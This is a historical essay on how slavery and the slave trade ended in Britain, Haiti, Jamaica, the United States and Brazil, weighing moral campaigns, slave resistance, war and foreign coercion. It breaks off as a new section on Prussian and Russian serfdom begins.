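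Besides the naval patrols, the estimate includes the compensation of 1833 and the cost of Britain's own withdrawal from the trade. Direct spending, the first two lines of the table, comes to only 0.14% of national income a year, compared with the average of 0.23% that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Most of the remaining cost is lost business, which is harder to measure. A merchant who moved his ships from slaves to cotton would have lost only the difference in profit, and a fall in exports reduces national income by less than its full amount if the workers and capital find other uses. The true loss may therefore have been well below 1.8%. A good part of the sacrifice was income from the slave trade itself, the largest single item in the estimate.

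A narrower comparison avoids some of these difficulties. *Britain Slavery and anti slavery* (2021), published by the advocacy group History Reclaimed, cites the historian David Eltis's finding that Britain spent almost as much suppressing the slave trade in 1816–62 as it had earned in profits from it over the 47 years before 1807.

The Royal Navy's patrols achieved less than their size might suggest. At their height, around 1850, they used more than 14% of the fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* puts the number freed at nearly 200,000, but even that is only about 6% of the 3.2 million people whom slavers took from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. The trade fell most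 after Brazil passed a law against it in 1850, which British naval pressure had helped to bring about. Kaufmann and Pape attribute a surge in slave exports in the late 1840s largely to Britain's Sugar Act, which had opened the British market to more slave-grown sugar.

British politicians knew that the patrols against the slave trade were expensive and kept them going. Gwee and Tan studied the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology best explained support for them. MPs also had seats to protect, and in close elections Dissenters could decide which party governed. Many MPs may therefore have been acting on their voters' principles rather than their own. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the voters' principles, because most of those who held them stood to lose money. In 1789, for example, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though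 they said they expected to lose exports to Africa.

### From belief to action

Brown argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, that people thought slavery wrong long before 1790 but rarely acted on that belief. Most moral traditions described slavery as "against nature" in some way, but people found reasons to live with it. Brown sees the same gap in his own life, and told 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of meat and knows he cannot defend it. In terms of the three steps of correction, Britons had largely taken the first, recognising the wrong, but not the second, wanting to act.

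Brown thinks the American Revolution made the second step possible. When American colonists protested against taxes in the 1760s and 1770s, their rights as British subjects gave them only a weak argument, because the British constitution made Parliament supreme. So they appealed to natural rights, which belong to everyone. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker writer in Philadelphia, asked how people who claimed such rights could own slaves. British writers asked the same question to expose the colonists as hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anybody, but their quarrel made slavery something people could be blamed for, rather than an unpleasant fact of life, and so people could also gain credit by opposing it.

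After Britain lost the war, several groups had a use for that credit. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, as Wyman-McCarthy notes, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their own identity. Thomas Clarkson, who did more than anyone to build the English movement, was in his twenties and, on Brown's account, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown does not think such motives made them insincere, because in his view hardly anyone joins a cause unconnected to the rest of their life.

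Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on religion. Many Dissenters believed that God punished nations for their sins, and they saw the loss of the American colonies as one such punishment. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church of England as parts of one corrupt system that oppressed Dissenters at home and slaves abroad. These beliefs help explain why they would give up so much for people they had never met. They also fit Brown's account of the timing, since both explanations depend on Britain's defeat in 1783. Kaufmann and Pape call the influence of American activists minor, while Brown regards Benezet's writings as the model for most antislavery publications of the next twenty years. Kaufmann and Pape's own evidence partly supports Brown. They report that John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, borrowed from Benezet, and that two American Quakers were the first to petition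 Parliament against slavery, in 1783.

Brown's explanation is hard to test, because there was only one American Revolution. But he notes that Quakers became abolitionists in Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small part of the workforce, while in Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slavery, the Quakers who objected soon fell silent. The two groups shared a religion, so the difference probably lay in how much they stood to lose by acting on it.

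### Whether abolition could easily have failed

The philosopher William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he argues that the end of slavery was not inevitable. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes the question behind MacAskill's argument, which is why an abolitionist campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s but in no earlier slave society. If economic growth or moral reflection normally led societies to abolish slavery, several should have done so independently. Brown maintains that no country abolished it without British example or force. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without them.

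The argument that abolition was unlikely because no other society reached it independently is weaker than it looks for the years after 1815. Britain was by then the most powerful country in the world and pressed its policy on all the others, so there would be no independent cases after that date whether abolition had been likely or not. Nobody can know whether Portugal or the Netherlands would have produced a movement of its own by 1900. The argument has to rest on the centuries before 1787, when most slave societies had no cheap print, no mass petitions and no parliament that had to take account of either. Their failure to abolish slavery shows only that abolition was unlikely under those conditions.

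The northern American states are the most awkward case for Brown. By his own account, antislavery organising began in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and New York in the 1770s and 1780s. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, seven years before the London committee existed. Brown also grants that Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding even without the Revolution. These states did have some connection to the British movement through shared Quaker networks and the same dispute over natural rights. Slaves never made up more than a fifth of their population, and in most places made up only 5% or 10%. The northern states therefore show that a society with little at stake could give up slavery without British pressure. They are much weaker evidence about whether Jamaica, Brazil or South Carolina could have done so, because slavery supported the whole economy there.

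France is another exception. The revolutionary government abolished slavery in the 1790s, during the revolt in Saint-Domingue, well before Britain had banned even the slave trade. Napoleon restored it in 1802, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute the final abolition of 1848 to that year's revolution rather than to British pressure. Britain still had some influence, since some French abolitionists had warned that it might stir up slave revolts in a future war. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. Brown's claim is therefore mostly right, but he states it too strongly.

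Other critics object to what MacAskill leaves out. He emphasizes Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who staged startling protests against slaveholders. Schliesser complains that this plays down earlier British critics of slavery such as Thomas Tryon, whom Lay admired, and neglects philosophers such as Adam Smith. If so many people had reached the same conclusion, the movement probably depended less on Lay than MacAskill suggests. But the objection also supports Brown's view, because a longer list of early critics makes it clearer that criticism alone achieved little.

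Schliesser's more serious objection is that MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery and neglects revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. Logos likewise objects that MacAskill treats moral and economic causes as if they worked separately, and that he omits Lay's hostility to the values of the marketplace. If revolts or wars could have ended slavery without a British campaign, the end of slavery might not have been contingent even if the campaign was.

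Wyman-McCarthy adds that MacAskill and Brown mean different things by contingency. MacAskill stresses activists' choices, while Brown stresses the unusual moment in which they acted. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. He is less consistent about how likely abolition was. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in the Asterisk interview he denied only that abolition was inevitable, and said he was not calling it unlikely or highly contingent.

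The evidence is much better for the date of abolition. When the Commons passed its bill in 1792, all sides thought abolition was too popular to delay for long, but the war with France helped delay it for another fifteen years. Slavers brought roughly 770,000 captives to the Americas in the 1790s. If that rate continued and British ships kept their 52% share, they carried about 600,000 people across the Atlantic during the delay.

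## Enslaved people who forced emancipation: Haiti, Jamaica and the American Civil War

While the British Parliament was rejecting bills against the slave trade in the 1790s, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, ended slavery itself by revolt. Their success supports Schliesser's complaint that MacAskill neglects revolution and war. It is also the clearest case of leverage, the power of the people harmed by a practice to inflict losses on those who maintain it. Suspects under judicial torture had almost no leverage, while enslaved people could burn the crop, stop working or fight for their owners' enemies. But slaves had rebelled since antiquity without ending slavery, so their leverage must usually have been too weak.

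### Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804

Saint-Domingue was the most valuable European colony in the world. In 1789 it had about 480,000 slaves, 30,000 whites and 28,000 free people partly or wholly of African descent (Popkin, 2014, *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)*). The free people of colour owned about a third of the slaves and made up most of the militia that kept the slaves under control. The French Revolution set the two ruling groups against each other, because the free people of colour demanded equal rights and most of the whites refused.

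On the night of 22–23 August 1791, slaves in the north of the colony rose, killed their masters and burned plantations. Their leaders at first asked for freedom for themselves and their families, and for other slaves to have three days a week to work for themselves. They did not yet demand an end to slavery. The whites conceded nothing. Although slaves outnumbered white colonists sixteen to one, the revolt was failing by the autumn of 1792, when French troops had regained most of the colony.

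War changed its prospects in 1793, when revolutionary France was fighting both Britain and Spain and each side needed soldiers in the Caribbean. White planters signed an agreement placing the colony under British rule. Macmillan's *Revolution in the Colonies* recounts that Spain, which held the other part of the island, offered freedom to rebels who joined its army, provided they kept everyone else in slavery. France's commissioners in the colony, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, had few troops and faced a hostile white population, so they had to offer the rebels more than Spain did.

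The commissioners widened their offer of freedom in stages. In June 1793, when white opponents tried to seize the main city, they promised freedom to slaves who fought for the Revolution. This failed to win over the rebels outside the city, according to Island Luminous, an online history of Haiti. In July they extended the offer to the soldiers' wives and children, and on 29 August Sonthonax decided that only freedom for everyone would bring the rebels over. By the end of October abolition covered the whole colony. *The Haitian Revolution Timeline*, which is unsigned, reports that the rebel general Toussaint Louverture had offered the French 5,000 to 6,000 troops in early June in return for general emancipation. If so, the French rejected general emancipation in June and began granting it in August.

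On 4 February 1794 the National Convention in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. Idealism played a part, but Popkin points out that France had little to lose, because Britain was threatening to take its Caribbean colonies anyway. The decree never took effect in France's two slave colonies in the Indian Ocean, which Britain was not threatening. Louverture switched to the French side in May with 4,000 troops, according to Mapping Haitian Revolution's *Emancipation and International Conflicts*. Britain sent more than 20,000 soldiers to Saint-Domingue during the 1790s, according to the historian David Geggus's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*, and withdrew in 1798.

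Peace with Britain in late 1801 let Napoleon send an army across the Atlantic. The army restored slavery in Guadeloupe with great bloodshed. In Saint-Domingue, Louverture stopped fighting in May 1802, and the French arrested him and shipped him to France, where he died in prison. But many former slaves fought on, and once it became clear that the French meant to restore slavery there too, Louverture's old generals rejoined them. Yellow fever killed the French commander and a large part of his army. War with Britain resumed in May 1803 and cut off French supplies. The French surrendered by the end of the year, and General Jean-Jacques Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

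The 1794 decree had also applied to Guadeloupe, so the law alone did not protect anyone. Emancipation lasted in Haiti because the former slaves could still fight for it. Even there, it might have failed if a longer peace in Europe or a milder epidemic had given Napoleon time to win.

### Jamaica, 1831–32

Jamaica's slaves had nearly the same advantage in numbers, about twelve for every white person, but no foreign army was seeking their support. Shortly after Christmas 1831, a strike organised by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, turned into a revolt. *Slave rebellions in the Caribbean hasten the end of slavery* (Gott, 2020) estimates that more than 20,000 people took part, while BlackPast's *The Baptist War (1831-1832)* gives a figure of as many as 60,000 of the island's 300,000 slaves. The rebels damaged about a tenth of the sugar estates, and British forces defeated them within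 about two weeks.

The Gazette's *This month in history* reports that 14 planters and over 200 slaves died in the fighting, and that the authorities then executed more than 300 people. Making Freedom's *Jamaica Rebellion* gives a much higher total of about 900 deaths among the enslaved. Sharpe was hanged on 23 May 1832.

A week later Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition, and in August 1833 Parliament passed the emancipation act. In *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32* (2022), the historian J. R. Ward calls the revolt the immediate cause of that vote. The Economic History Society's research summary of the same title adds that Parliament wanted to prevent renewed disorder. Gott argues that forty years of revolts, ending with this one, forced a reluctant government to act.

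The timing fits, but the Reform Act and the election of 1832 had also strengthened the abolitionists in Parliament. The two causes are hard to separate because, as Ward notes, some historians see the revolt as a result of the surge in British campaigning in 1830–31. Revolt alone also had a poor record. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* counts about 70 revolts planned by slaves in British colonies between 1649 and 1833.

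Unlike most earlier rebels, the Jamaican rebels had sympathisers with political power. Many of them were Baptists, and Baptists and other Dissenters in Britain now had enough votes to matter. According to an admiring missionary memoir, the starting point for Haigh's (2020) thesis on the subject, British outrage at the persecution of missionaries in the Caribbean was crucial to the passage of the act. Such a memoir is likely to exaggerate what missionaries achieved. Still, the revolt probably hastened emancipation by making slavery look dangerous to keep and by showing British voters how planters defended it. There is much less reason to think it would have done so without a campaign against slavery already under way.

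### Flight to Union lines in the American Civil War

In March 1861, a month before the war began, eight runaways came to Fort Pickens, a federal fort in Florida, believing that the soldiers would free them. The commander handed them to the local sheriff, who returned them to their owner. On 24 May three men who had been building Confederate fortifications escaped to Fortress Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. General Benjamin Butler kept them as "contraband of war" and put them to work, and his superiors in Washington approved. By the end of July about 900 people had followed them.

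By then the army had a use for the fugitives. *Who Freed the Slaves?* (Berlin, 1997) explains that each person who crossed the lines was both a loss to the Confederacy and a gain to the Union. In August 1861 Congress took away owners' claims to slaves they had used to support the rebellion. In March 1862 it forbade soldiers to return fugitives, and in July it freed those whose owners were disloyal. On 1 January 1863 President Abraham Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation freed the slaves in territory still in rebellion, though it exempted the loyal slave states and some occupied areas. It also opened the way to enlisting Black men on a large scale.

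About 500,000 people, an eighth of the enslaved population, fled to Union-held areas, according to Civil War Monitor's *The Refugees*. House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College, puts the number at more than 400,000, while the historian Amy Murrell Taylor, in Civil War Monitor's *Episode 7*, suspects that it was above half a million. About 179,000 Black men served in the Union army, a tenth of its strength, and another 19,000 in the navy, according to the National Archives' *Black Soldiers in the U.S. Military During the Civil War*. More than 135,000 of the soldiers had been slaves, according to Berlin.

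### Du Bois's general strike

In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the Black American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois argued that this flight was a general strike, "a strike on a wide basis against the conditions of work", and that it decided the war. The South could send so many white men to fight because slaves grew the food and dug the defences. At first most slaves waited, since Union officers were sending fugitives back and the Confederacy seemed to be winning. Once they saw that the Union armies would not or could not return them, and that their masters might lose, they left and went to work for the Union.

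The general strike Du Bois described was unusual because most slaves never left. He himself estimated that ten stayed for each one who escaped. The essay *DuBois's "General Strike"* still defends his main claim, treating the transfer of half a million workers from the planters to the Union as indispensable to the Union's victory, though not the only cause. If anything, Du Bois overlooked the disruption on plantations that the army never reached.

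The same essay rejects his view that the North stumbled into emancipation. Republicans had predicted for years that slaves would flee to an invading army, and an ally told Lincoln so in a letter within weeks of the first shots. On this account, the strike succeeded because the governing party was already hostile to slavery. The correction is fair, but it makes Union policy look more consistent than it was. Berlin describes orders from late 1861 that tried to keep fugitives out of the army's camps. Some fugitives settled just outside and came back with food, information and offers of work until soldiers let them in. Congress may have been readier than many generals to act against slavery, but the fugitives forced the generals to decide whether to take them in.

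McPherson (1995), in *Who Freed the Slaves?*, gives most of the credit to the war and to Lincoln. Slavery had existed in North America for more than two centuries, every slave revolt there had failed, and in 1860 slavery was more profitable and more entrenched than ever. McPherson thinks it would almost certainly have lasted several more decades without the war. Lincoln refused the compromises that might have avoided war, and the millions who could not escape depended on a Union victory. Berlin replies that historians who stress the slaves' part never said that slaves freed themselves alone. He calls the slaves "the prime movers in the emancipation drama".

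McPherson is right that the war came first, as the runaways at Fort Pickens learned. But a war to save the Union did not have to end slavery. Before his inauguration, Lincoln had offered to support the Corwin Amendment, and by McPherson's account he turned to emancipation in the summer of 1862, after the Confederate general Robert E. Lee had ended hopes of an early victory. If the Union had won that spring, slavery might well have survived. The long war made Black labour and soldiers valuable enough to change the terms on which the Union would accept peace.

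### Why earlier revolts had not ended slavery

The gladiator Spartacus led a slave army against Rome in the first century BC, and the Zanj, enslaved Africans in southern Iraq, rebelled in the ninth century, but neither revolt ended a slave system. In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, the historian João Pedro Marques uses the long history of slave revolts to challenge scholars who credit abolition mainly to rebel slaves. If resistance leads to abolition, he argues, these scholars have to explain why it did not do so in antiquity or the Middle Ages. Marques also argues that in most Western countries no revolt preceded the emancipation law, and that revolt was generally neither necessary nor sufficient for abolition.

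This refutes the claim that revolts regularly end slavery, but a revolt can help cause emancipation without being necessary or sufficient for it. History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution*, by contrast, argues that historians still understate what the slaves of the French colonies did to free themselves. In Saint-Domingue, at least, it is hard to see why the commissioners would have offered general freedom in 1793 without a revolt.

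Popkin attributes the rebels' success in Saint-Domingue to divisions among the colony's rulers and to Louverture's skill in playing foreign powers against one another. Jamaica's rulers were not divided by war and faced no rival power, and the rebels there lost quickly. But civil wars and rival empires existed before 1790, so they cannot fully explain why slave systems began to fall only then.

Spain offered freedom to the rebels who would fight and kept the rest enslaved, a policy that could strengthen its army without ending slavery. Sonthonax could offer freedom to everyone because he served a revolution that had declared all men free and equal in rights. The contrast suggests that by the 1790s some powerful people were willing to consider ending slavery altogether, as hardly any had been before. Later, the Jamaican rebels had sympathisers among British voters, and the Republicans in Washington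 believed that free labour was better than slavery. People willing to consider abolition still needed a reason to act, however, and France left the slaves in its Indian Ocean colonies in bondage even though it freed those of Saint-Domingue.

### What it cost them

Many of the former slaves of Saint-Domingue did not get the freedom they wanted after the victory. Louverture needed plantation income to pay his army, so he sent most of them back to the fields. They received wages and more free time, but they could not leave or farm land of their own. He gave many of his officers large estates, and Popkin traces Haiti's later domination by a military elite partly to this arrangement.

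In the United States, Black soldiers took home $7 a month while white soldiers received $13, until Congress equalised their pay in June 1864. Nearly 40,000 Black soldiers died, more than one in five, mostly from disease. Union recruiters forced some fugitives from slavery into the army. At Tunnel Hill in Tennessee, more than 1,000 refugees had built a village of 240 houses by the summer of 1864. That September, Confederate cavalry under Nathan Bedford Forrest burned every house. Five months earlier, at Fort Pillow, Forrest's men had killed nearly 200 Black soldiers who had surrendered.

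Haiti also had to deal with states that still held slaves. The United States did not recognise it until 1862. France recognised it in 1825, but only in return for an indemnity to the colonists who had lost their property. The people who had been enslaved and their children paid that indemnity, whereas British taxpayers later paid the compensation to Britain's slaveowners.

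## Slavery ended under foreign pressure: Brazil and the last abolitions

Brazil stopped importing slaves soon after 1850, when British warships entered its ports and exchanged fire with its coastal forts. Its parliament abolished slavery itself in 1888, without any threat of force from abroad. Brazil therefore offers a comparison between reform from within and external coercion, in which one state uses force, threats or conditions to make another end a practice. The comparison is imperfect because Brazilian officials had to enforce the first reform and foreign opinion helped bring about the second.

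### A law for the English to see

Brazil declared independence from Portugal in 1822 and needed other states to recognise it. The British Foreign Secretary, George Canning, saw that this put Brazil "at our mercy" over the slave trade. Leslie Bethell's *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)* recounts how Canning required Brazil to abolish the trade in return for recognition, much as the Council of Europe later made ending the death penalty a condition of membership. In a treaty of 1826, Brazil agreed that the trade would become illegal three years after ratification. The British negotiator admitted that Brazil had conceded this and a commercial treaty against "the views and wishes of the whole Empire". The commercial treaty capped tariffs on British goods at 15% and gave British residents their own magistrates, so Brazilians first encountered abolition as one of several foreign demands on a weak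 new state.

The trade became illegal under the treaty in March 1830, and Brazil's parliament passed its own ban in November 1831. Brazilians described the law as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see". Officials seized some captives in the first few years and then largely gave up. Coffee planters wanted more workers, and successive governments were neither willing nor able to refuse them. Between 1831 and 1850, slavers illegally landed more than 750,000 people in Brazil, or over 37,000 a year.

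Brazil's diplomats obstructed the treaty too, by constantly disputing what it covered, according to *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, a legal history of the treaty's enforcement. These disputes slowed the suppression of the trade but also protected Brazil's independence from growing British interference. That made it easier for Brazilians with no stake in the trade to side with those who had one.

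### Warships in Brazilian ports

In 1844 Brazil cancelled both its commercial treaty with Britain and the treaty against the slave trade. Britain responded in 1845 with the Aberdeen Act, named after the British Foreign Secretary. The act treated the trade as piracy and sent Brazilian slave ships captured by British captains to British courts, instead of the joint Anglo-Brazilian courts used until then. Brazil fiercely contested the act's legality, and Bethell thinks it may well have been illegal.

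The act did not reduce the trade. Slavers landed 60,000 captives in 1848, the highest yearly figure on record. The US minister in Rio de Janeiro, David Tod, thought American ships had carried half of the 50,000 or so who arrived the next year. His British counterpart saw little chance of progress with any Brazilian government and reported that all parties were "alike in their hatred of us". In London, politicians and newspapers increasingly doubted that the costly patrols were worth continuing.

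In 1850 Lord Palmerston, by then Foreign Secretary, strengthened the squadron and ordered it to seize suspected slave ships inside Brazilian waters and harbours. In July a British warship and the fort at Paranaguá fired on each other. Brazil's foreign minister, Paulino Soares de Sousa, could expect such clashes to continue and disrupt the coastal trade, and perhaps to lead to a blockade or war. Brazil was already preparing to fight the Argentine ruler Juan Manuel de Rosas over Uruguay. On 4 September 1850 Brazil enacted a new law against the slave trade, and this time police chiefs, magistrates and provincial presidents enforced it. Only 3,278 captives arrived in 1851, about 95% fewer than in 1848, and fewer than 1,000 in 1852. The last known attempt to land captives was in 1855.

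### The navy and Brazilian politics

Bethell argued in 1970 that British pressure ended the Brazilian slave trade. Other historians have since pointed to slaveholders' fears of revolt and of yellow fever. Dale Graden uses the label "Enlightenment School" for accounts that credit Brazilian statesmen and the British navy, and puts more weight on resistance by the slaves. In *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, Needell (2001) reviews the evidence on slavery, the trade and the fever. He doubts the newer explanations and agrees that British pressure was central, but he gives Brazil's leaders and political history a larger part than Bethell did.

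The timing supports Bethell and Needell. The best-known revolt, by African Muslims in the city of Salvador in 1835, came 13 years before the trade peaked. If fear of another revolt was enough to stop imports, it should have done so sooner. Imports collapsed within months of the navy entering the ports. Paulino told foreign diplomats that his cabinet had already committed to ending the trade, but his party had been the trade's main defender during the years of smuggling, and he had good reason to present a forced decision as voluntary.

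British pressure had been failing for twenty years, and greater force is only part of the reason it succeeded in 1850. Bethell himself points out that Brazil's central government had grown much stronger and richer during the 1840s and could now ignore the slaveowners, perhaps for the first time since independence. The market also had a temporary glut of slaves, so planters lost less by the ban than they would have in a shortage. The British naval threat gave ministers a reason to act, but the same threat against the weaker governments of the 1830s might have produced only another unenforced law. Brazil also policed the ban abroad. During the 1850s, its consuls in Portugal tracked slave traders who had fled or returned there, in case they tried to start again.

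### Slavery after the slave trade

Slavery lasted another 38 years. Brazil had between two and two and a half million slaves at mid-century, more than any country in the Americas except the United States. In the United States, the slave population grew three- or fourfold between the end of legal imports in 1808 and the Civil War. In Brazil, it began to shrink as soon as imports stopped, because slaves had fewer children and died younger, and by 1872 it was down to 1.5 million. The ban therefore weakened slavery in Brazil, which the American ban had not done in the South.

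Slavery declined slowly in Brazil. Bethell's *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* rejects the idea that it would have died out by itself soon after 1870, when it was still highly profitable. The emperor, Pedro II, was the first to put the future of slavery on the political agenda. In January 1864, during the American Civil War, he told his new prime minister that they had to think about slavery so that Brazil would not repeat its experience with the slave trade. Britain had blockaded Rio a year earlier in another dispute. Fear of foreign force was only one of Pedro's motives, as he had also come to think that slavery could no longer be justified.

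The result was the Law of Free Birth of 1871, often called the free-womb law, which the lower house passed by 61 votes to 35. From then on, nobody in Brazil was born a slave. But the law freed no one who was already enslaved, and a master could make the children of his slaves work for him until they were 21. A fund to buy slaves' freedom did so little that fewer than 1% of slaves gained their freedom under the law in ten years. The law also set up a national register of slaves. Britain had long maintained that all the people imported since 1830 and their descendants were legally free, but registration turned them into lawful property.

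### The campaign and the flight from the plantations

A lasting abolitionist movement formed only around 1880. Its best-known leader, Joaquim Nabuco, was a young member of parliament from a political family in the north-eastern province of Pernambuco. In 1880 he proposed to end slavery within ten years and compensate the owners, but only 18 deputies voted to debate the bill. Outside parliament the movement grew quickly. Bethell cites a count of some 230 abolitionist associations founded between 1878 and 1885. They often met in theatres, where they put on music or plays to raise money to buy slaves' freedom. At the end of the evening, some of the slaves received their freedom papers on stage.

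The campaigners also turned patriotic feeling against slavery, though Brazilians had once defended the slave trade against British interference. Since 1843 a British law had forbidden British subjects to own slaves anywhere in the world. Campbell's *Making Abolition Brazilian* shows how abolitionists used this law to stir up outrage against British slaveholders in Brazil, including a mining company in Minas Gerais. The company had rented more than 1,000 slaves in the 1840s under a contract to free them after 14 years, but never did. Nabuco exposed the case in 1879, and the 223 who were still alive gained their freedom in 1882.

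In 1884 the north-eastern province of Ceará became the first to free all its slaves. It had only about 20,000, partly because traders had been selling slaves from the north to the coffee provinces of the south. Parliament still resisted, and that year a government lost a confidence vote, 59 to 52, over a bill to free slaves aged 60 or more without compensating their owners. The bill would also have freed some people under 60, because many owners had overstated their slaves' ages to make it look as if the slaves had arrived before the ban of 1831. A weaker law passed in 1885 made slaves in their early sixties work for up to three more years. *The Times* of London calculated that slavery could now legally last until 1935.

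The slaves made that timetable irrelevant. In 1886, after two men sentenced to 300 lashes each had died from the flogging, parliament abolished flogging as a punishment for slaves. Owners had warned that plantation discipline would collapse without the whip, and it did. In the second half of 1887, slaves left plantations in São Paulo and neighbouring provinces in unprecedented numbers, and abolitionists helped them reach the cities and hide there. As in Virginia in 1861, much depended on whether soldiers would send fugitives back. Many junior officers no longer wanted to, and in October the regent, Princess Isabel, agreed to excuse the army from doing so. Many owners then promised their remaining slaves freedom in return for up to three more years of work.

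The coffee planters of São Paulo had meanwhile found other workers. The provincial government paid the passage of European immigrants, mostly Italians, whose numbers rose from 5,000 in 1884 to 32,000 in 1887. This is a clear case of substitution, and it changed votes. Antônio Prado, one of São Paulo's leading politicians, left the pro-slavery cabinet in 1887 and supported abolition the next year. Most of the last opponents of abolition in parliament came from the older coffee districts of Rio de Janeiro province, where planters had bought slaves at high prices and had no cheap replacement for them.

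In May 1888 the lower house passed immediate abolition by 83 votes to 9 and the Senate by 46 to 6, with no compensation for owners. The law freed between 250,000 and 500,000 people, so at least two-thirds of the slave population of 1872 had already died, fled or been freed. It mostly confirmed what had already happened, unlike the 1831 law, which had been far ahead of practice. Abolition came 19 years after the first wave of abolitionist associations in 1869. Nabuco had wanted land and schooling for the freed people, but parliament provided neither.

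Cuba had been the only other large slave society left in the Americas. Spain's parliament abolished slavery there in 1880 but kept the former slaves working for their masters under a system much like British apprenticeship. Spain ended that system in 1886.

### Whether imposed change lasts

One view is that coercion produces laws that go unenforced. A government under threat has every reason to concede as little as possible, and it gives up almost nothing by passing a law it doesn't enforce. The 1831 ban is a strong example. Even the Africans whom the courts and the Brazilian authorities freed from slave ships often gained little. The government hired them out, supposedly for 14 years at most, and most ended up living much like slaves. The last 5,000 or so received their freedom papers in 1864, again after British pressure.

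Mauritania has had a similar gap, though with no foreign navy at its ports. Its government abolished slavery in 1981, nineteen years after Saudi Arabia did, but did not make slaveholding a specific crime until 2007. During those 26 years, masters who ignored abolition had little to fear from the courts. Hereditary slavery continues despite both laws.

The opposing view is that an imposed rule can shape what people later accept as normal, or at least give reformers something to use. Brazil's 1831 ban on importing slaves eventually gave reformers a legal basis for freeing people. Luís Gama, who had himself been sold into slavery and later freed, went to court on behalf of Africans whom slavers had imported after the ban, and of their descendants. Brazil had passed the law to satisfy the British, but it was freeing people half a century later because some Brazilians now wanted to enforce it.

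In 1858 Palmerston argued that Brazil would keep the slave trade closed only as long as Britain held the Aberdeen Act in reserve. Britain repealed the act in 1869, and the trade did not come back, although São Paulo's planters badly needed labour in the following years. This is good evidence that the ban no longer depended on the British threat, but weaker evidence of a moral change, since Britain could have passed the act again and Brazilian slaveowners stood to gain from the rising price of slaves.

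Coercion also worked better against the trade than it could have against slavery itself. A navy could catch slave ships at sea or close the ports, but it could not inspect plantations hundreds of miles inland. Ending the trade was also a demand that Brazil could accept. In 1850 William Gladstone, a future prime minister, told the House of Commons that Britain had the right to make war on Brazil to free everyone imported since 1830, though he hoped it would never use that right, and it never did. Brazil's minister in London later answered the same claim by saying that these people made up most of the slaves of working age and that freeing them would destroy the empire.

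After 1850 foreign influence worked mostly through embarrassment. By the 1860s Emperor Pedro II was acutely aware that every Spanish American republic had abolished slavery. Nabuco spent years in London supplying *The Times* with stories about Brazilian slavery because educated Brazilians read the paper. Bethell thinks this kind of pressure could move the emperor and the political elite, though probably not the slaveowners. It also depended on Brazilians who could turn foreign disapproval into votes, and there were very few of them before the late 1860s.

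### What changed the coercing power

If British force ended the Brazilian slave trade, the explanation lies largely in why British voters and ministers cared about ending it. External coercion can spread a reversal, but it cannot explain the first one. It also makes the historical record look more encouraging than it is, because ten countries abolishing a practice under compulsion from one powerful country is closer to one case of moral correction than to eleven. The view that Britain forced other countries to abolish is the strongest form of Brown's claim that abolition elsewhere depended on Britain. It fits the Brazilian slave trade well but Brazilian slavery only in part, since slaves, campaigners and immigrants were mostly responsible for ending slavery there in the 1880s.

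A state's power to impose a reform is also no evidence that the reform is good. Britain used the same advantage over Brazil to obtain low tariffs and special judges for its merchants. Its policy was inconsistent too, since the Sugar Act of 1846 worked against the navy's patrols. *British Empire and the Suppression of the Slave Trade to Brazil* (2018) therefore studies suppression together with Britain's experiment in free trade.

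The result also depended on British politics at the time. Palmerston sent the navy into Brazilian harbours when support for the patrols was weakening in Britain. If Parliament had withdrawn the squadron in 1849, the patrols would have ended just after the Brazilian slave trade reached its highest level, when no organised movement in Brazil was yet trying to stop it.

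## Serfdom in Prussia and Russia: reform after military defeat

Prussia freed its serfs in 1807 and Russia in 1861, each soon after losing a war. No foreign power ordered them to, whereas Britain used its navy to make Brazil stop importing slaves. Prussia and Russia are therefore good cases for studying interstate competition, in which a state reforms itself to keep up with its rivals.

### Who gained from serfdom

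Serfdom had disappeared from western Europe by the end of the Middle Ages, but it spread and became stricter further east over the following centuries. A Russian serf could not legally leave the estate where he lived, and he owed its noble owner unpaid field work, payments in money or goods, or both. As Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015) explain in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, the owner could also flog, imprison or sell his serfs, or exile them to Siberia. In Prussia, the eastern landlords, known as Junkers, held police powers and ran their own courts, and their serfs needed permission to marry, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Reform, Prussian-style*.

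Russian nobles originally had to serve the tsar in return for the labour of their serfs, so the state gained from the arrangement too. In 1762 the government released the nobles from compulsory service but left them their serfs.

Many Russian peasants were never serfs. Serfs made up 43% of the rural population of European Russia in 1858, according to a 2017 draft of Markevich and Zhuravskaya's *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*. The share ranged from 0.1% in the northern province of Arkhangelsk to 83% in Mogilev, in present-day Belarus. Most non-serf peasants were state peasants, who lived on government land and were formally free.

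### Prussia after Jena

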